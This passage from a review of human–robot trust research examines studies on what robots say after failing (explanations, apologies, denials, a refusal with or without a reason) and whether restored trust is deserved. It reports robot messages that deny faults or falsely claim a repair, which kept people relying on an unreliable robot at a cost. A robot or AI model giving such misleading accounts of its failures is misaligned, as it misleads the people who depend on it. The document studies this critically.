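The cat's owners experienced no failures until the fourth week, but the scout robot with the faulty camera made mistakes throughout its missions. *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2017) examined how 105 of the robot's teammates responded to those mistakes. It used the same messages as the researchers' 2016 work, and probably the same data, so it is best read as a closer look at that experiment.

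Participants rated their trust after each of three missions, so the study cannot show how far trust fell after any one mistake. (Desai and colleagues, who measured trust during a run, found that the timing of failures mattered.) The researchers grouped participants by whether they followed the robot's wrong advice and whether they followed its next recommendation, which was right. Trust was highest among people who rejected the wrong advice and then followed the right recommendation. The other groups, including people who accepted the mistake and people who rejected both recommendations, did not differ significantly from one another.

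Trust also became more closely tied to how well people used the robot.

| Correlation with trust | Mission 1 | Mission 2 | Mission 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of advice followed | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Share of correct decisions | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that trust may depend less on believing the robot is right than on understanding when it is right. That would support the calibration view, because the most trusting people also caught the robot's errors. But experience with the robot may not explain this link. In the 2016 results, telling participants the robot's confidence or three sensor readings improved both their decisions and their trust. The correlations combine these participants with others who were told only the robot's verdict, so the messages could account for much of the link.

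Every robot in this study had the same broken camera, yet as people gained experience, their ratings increasingly followed their own success with the robot. If they had been judging only the robot's ability, their ratings should have become more alike. People therefore seem to learn from experience how well they and the robot work together, which is useful to know but can hide a fault in one of them.

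### Explanations, apologies and denials after a failure

When a robot fails, designers often want it to say something that will repair trust. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, estimated how well several kinds of message do this. In an online hospital simulation, participants counted medicines and arranged their delivery. For each of 60 deliveries, they either steered a robot by hand or let it work alone, in which case it succeeded 75 percent of the time.

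After a failure, the robot gave a short explanation ("I mixed up the room numbers"), a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial. In one of the long explanations, the robot blamed a smudge on the camera and said a staff member had cleaned the lens, "so this won't happen again".

The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model in which a person is always in one of two unobserved states, high or low trust. They used people's choices to estimate how likely a person is to move between the states after each event.

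| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 21% |
| Failure with a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure with a long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure with an apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Failure with a denial | 88% | 0% |

Of the robots' responses to failure, denials preserved trust best and long explanations restored it best, though a success restored trust about twice as often as a long explanation. A trusting person who saw three failures in a row would have a 68 percent chance of still having high trust if the robots denied every failure, but only a 30 percent chance if the robots apologised. For simple deliveries, people with high trust always sent the robot, while people with low trust sent it about half the time.

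The robots' success rate stayed at 75 percent even after one reported that somebody had fixed the fault. Each delivery also involved a robot with a new name, so nobody could find out whether a particular robot kept its promise. The scoring shows what the restored trust was worth. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and a delivery by hand earned 30. Sending the robot therefore earned an average of

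0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points

which is 17.5 fewer than delivering by hand. The robot would have needed a success rate of about 87 percent to be the better choice. A message that persuaded people to go back to using it cost them points.

This is one of the clearest examples of inflated trust in the research on robots, but the estimates are uncertain because they come from only 16 people and the paper gives no margins of error. Every failure in the study also came with a message, so the results cannot show that a denial preserves trust better than silence. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials when the robot is at fault. They hope to use the model to adjust trust in real time. Like the drone's warnings, this would require a good estimate of the robot's reliability.

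### A robot that refuses to help

A robot can also damage trust by doing something sensible that its partner does not understand. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with a fire because it was leading someone out of the building, though the players could not see this. It told half of the players only "I'm busy" and the rest that it had to help someone evacuate first. It became available again after 30 seconds.

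| Trust (1–10) | Before the refusal | At the refusal | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.1 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| With the reason | 8.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely, and the difference at the end of the game was significant. Someone who measured trust only at the moment of refusal would have concluded that explaining did not work.

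The longer questionnaire gives weaker support. On a 100-point scale, trust was 6.4 points lower after the game than before it in the group that heard "I'm busy", and 5.8 points lower in the other group. The two falls were nearly the same size, although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first was statistically significant.

The extra recovery in trust was probably deserved, since the robot had a good reason and went back to helping. The reason could also help a player predict the next refusal, because the robot would presumably leave again if it found another person in danger. But the players couldn't confirm that anyone needed rescuing, so a robot that gave the same reason falsely might have recovered just as much trust. Some of the difference may also have come from tone, because "I'm busy" is curt. Giving a third group a polite refusal without a reason could have tested this.

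### Errors and deliberate choices

An explanation for a failure can reveal something a person would rather not hear. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), Kox, Hennekens and colleagues had 44 students follow a virtual guide through areas with hidden explosives. The guide was a four-legged robot for half of the students and a human soldier for the rest. On each of two missions, a harmless explosion went off just ahead. After one, the guide said its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. After the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time.

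The students rated the guide's ability, its benevolence (whether it would act in their interest) and its integrity on scales from 1 to 5. The robot and the soldier received similar ratings, so the averages combine them.

| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sensor | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
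| | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Quickest route | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The rise in ability ratings after the first explanation is odd, because the guide had just admitted that it could not detect the explosives it was supposed to find. It didn't claim that anyone had replaced the sensor, and the students gave their last ratings before they learned whether its next instruction was safe, so they had no new evidence of competence. The researchers had expected the admission to hinder the recovery of ability ratings. They suggest that it may have worked as an apology, and that some students judged the guide separately from its sensor. One student with the robot wrote, "It bases its decisions on what its sensors detect." That is true, but it isn't a good reason to trust the robot's instructions when the sensor is faulty.

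The second explanation looks more like calibration. It showed that the guide would accept danger to save time, and the students then thought it cared less about them. Someone who knows this could keep a greater distance when the mission is running late. Kox and colleagues say that the aim should be calibrated trust and that a fall in trust can be sensible.

Both conclusions are uncertain because every student heard an explanation, and some trust might have returned without one. The study of the apologetic robot that fetched bricks has the same weakness. The students were also told to stay close to the guide, so the experiment could not show whether they would otherwise have relied on it less.

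### One fault in a week

Most of these studies lasted an hour or less. *Explainable artificial agents* (Papagni, 2022) includes a longer experiment, later published in *Trust Development and Explainability* (Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues, 2024), though it used software rather than a robot. Over seven working days, 171 people prepared for quizzes with an adviser that picked out the important parts of a text. For some, it gave a bad recommendation on the fourth day. Some participants had access to explanations, including one that gave an inaccurate algorithm as the reason for the bad recommendation.

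| Trust (0–100) | Day 3 | Day 4 (fault) | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, with explanation | 83.9 | 73.8 | 84.6 |
| Faulty, without explanation | 84.6 | 75.2 | 79.9 |

The study concludes that explaining the fault sped up recovery, but the evidence is weak. It bases its conclusion on a rise from the fourth day to the fifth that was significant only with an explanation, yet the two groups did not differ significantly on the fifth day (p = 0.31). By the end of the week, the groups' ratings of the adviser's trustworthiness did not differ significantly either.

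The first day's results matter more to the question of whether explanations inflate trust. Trust began at 86 among people with access to explanations and 85 among those without, which is no sign of inflation. While the adviser worked properly, trust did not change significantly in either group. In interviews, several participants said they wanted explanations to be available even if they never read them. Such people might trust a system more because it offers explanations, without learning anything from them.

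### Why restored trust is not calibrated trust

The adviser gave only good recommendations after the fourth day, so people were right to trust it again. But the delivery robots were still as unreliable as before when people went back to them, so going back was a mistake. A questionnaire would show trust recovering in both cases, so researchers need to know whether the fault persisted to judge whether the recovery is a mistake.

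An explanation can still help when the fault remains, if people can use it to predict the next failure. Suppose a delivery robot fails on 25 of 100 trips. Its sensor often misses glass doors, and 20 of the failures happen on the 30 trips to a ward that has them. The scoring is the same as in the delivery experiment.

| What the robot says after failing | What the person does next | Points over 100 trips |
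|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, it won't happen again" | Sends the robot every time | 1,250 |
| Nothing | Loses trust and delivers everything by hand | 3,000 |
| "I have trouble seeing glass doors" | Delivers by hand only to that ward | 3,650 |

The apology does more harm than silence here because it restores trust that the robot doesn't deserve. After the last message, the person trusts the robot on most wards and distrusts it on one. If someone then replaced the sensor and the robot failed on only 7 trips in 100, sending it every time would earn 3,950 points. Complete trust would then be warranted, and an explanation that reported the repair should restore it.

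The studies differ in how well they can separate a deserved recovery from inflation.

| Study | Did the fault remain? | Could people act on their trust? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mangalindan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Returning to the robot was a mistake, but not whether the messages caused it |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | The most trusting people were rejecting errors, but not why |
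| Kox and colleagues | Apparently | No | Ratings of ability rose after an admitted weakness |
| Webb and colleagues | No, the robot resumed helping | Hardly, as some fires needed the robot | Trust recovered further with a reason |
| Zafari and colleagues | No | Yes, by reading the full text | Trust recovered when it should have |

A better experiment would fix the fault for half the participants and leave it in place for the others. In each half, the robot would tell some people what went wrong and whether it had been fixed, and only apologise to the rest. If people who heard the explanation resumed using the repaired robot but avoided the unrepaired one in situations where it fails, the explanation would have calibrated their reliance. If they resumed using both equally, the explanation would only have excused the failure.

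### Lowering trust as well as repairing it

In *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, De Visser and colleagues (2020) argue that when people trust a robot less than it deserves, it should try to repair their trust, for instance with an apology or an explanation. When they trust it too much, it should lower their expectations, which the paper calls trust dampening. The paper also argues that goodwill builds up or wears away as people and robots work together, and that it affects how their relationship survives a failure.

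Goodwill is useful if it stops someone from abandoning a reliable robot after one mistake, but it could also keep people trusting an unreliable one for too long. A robot that is good at apologising therefore also needs a way to lower trust. Papagni notes research suggesting that explanations can reduce trust in an untrustworthy system.

The studies of repeated use cover trust repair much more than dampening. In the cat experiment, the closest thing to dampening was the video of the robot botching a meal, and most of its effect on trust was gone within a week. A single warning at the start may therefore have little effect on someone who has since watched the robot succeed every day. A warning is probably most useful after a long run of successes, when people have begun to check less often, and just before a task the robot is more likely to fail.

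An experiment with the feeding robot could test this. On the twentieth day, the robot could warn people that its food container is running low and that it often jams when that happens. If people then checked the robot more often until someone refilled the container, and less often afterwards, the warning would have corrected their reliance when experience no longer did.
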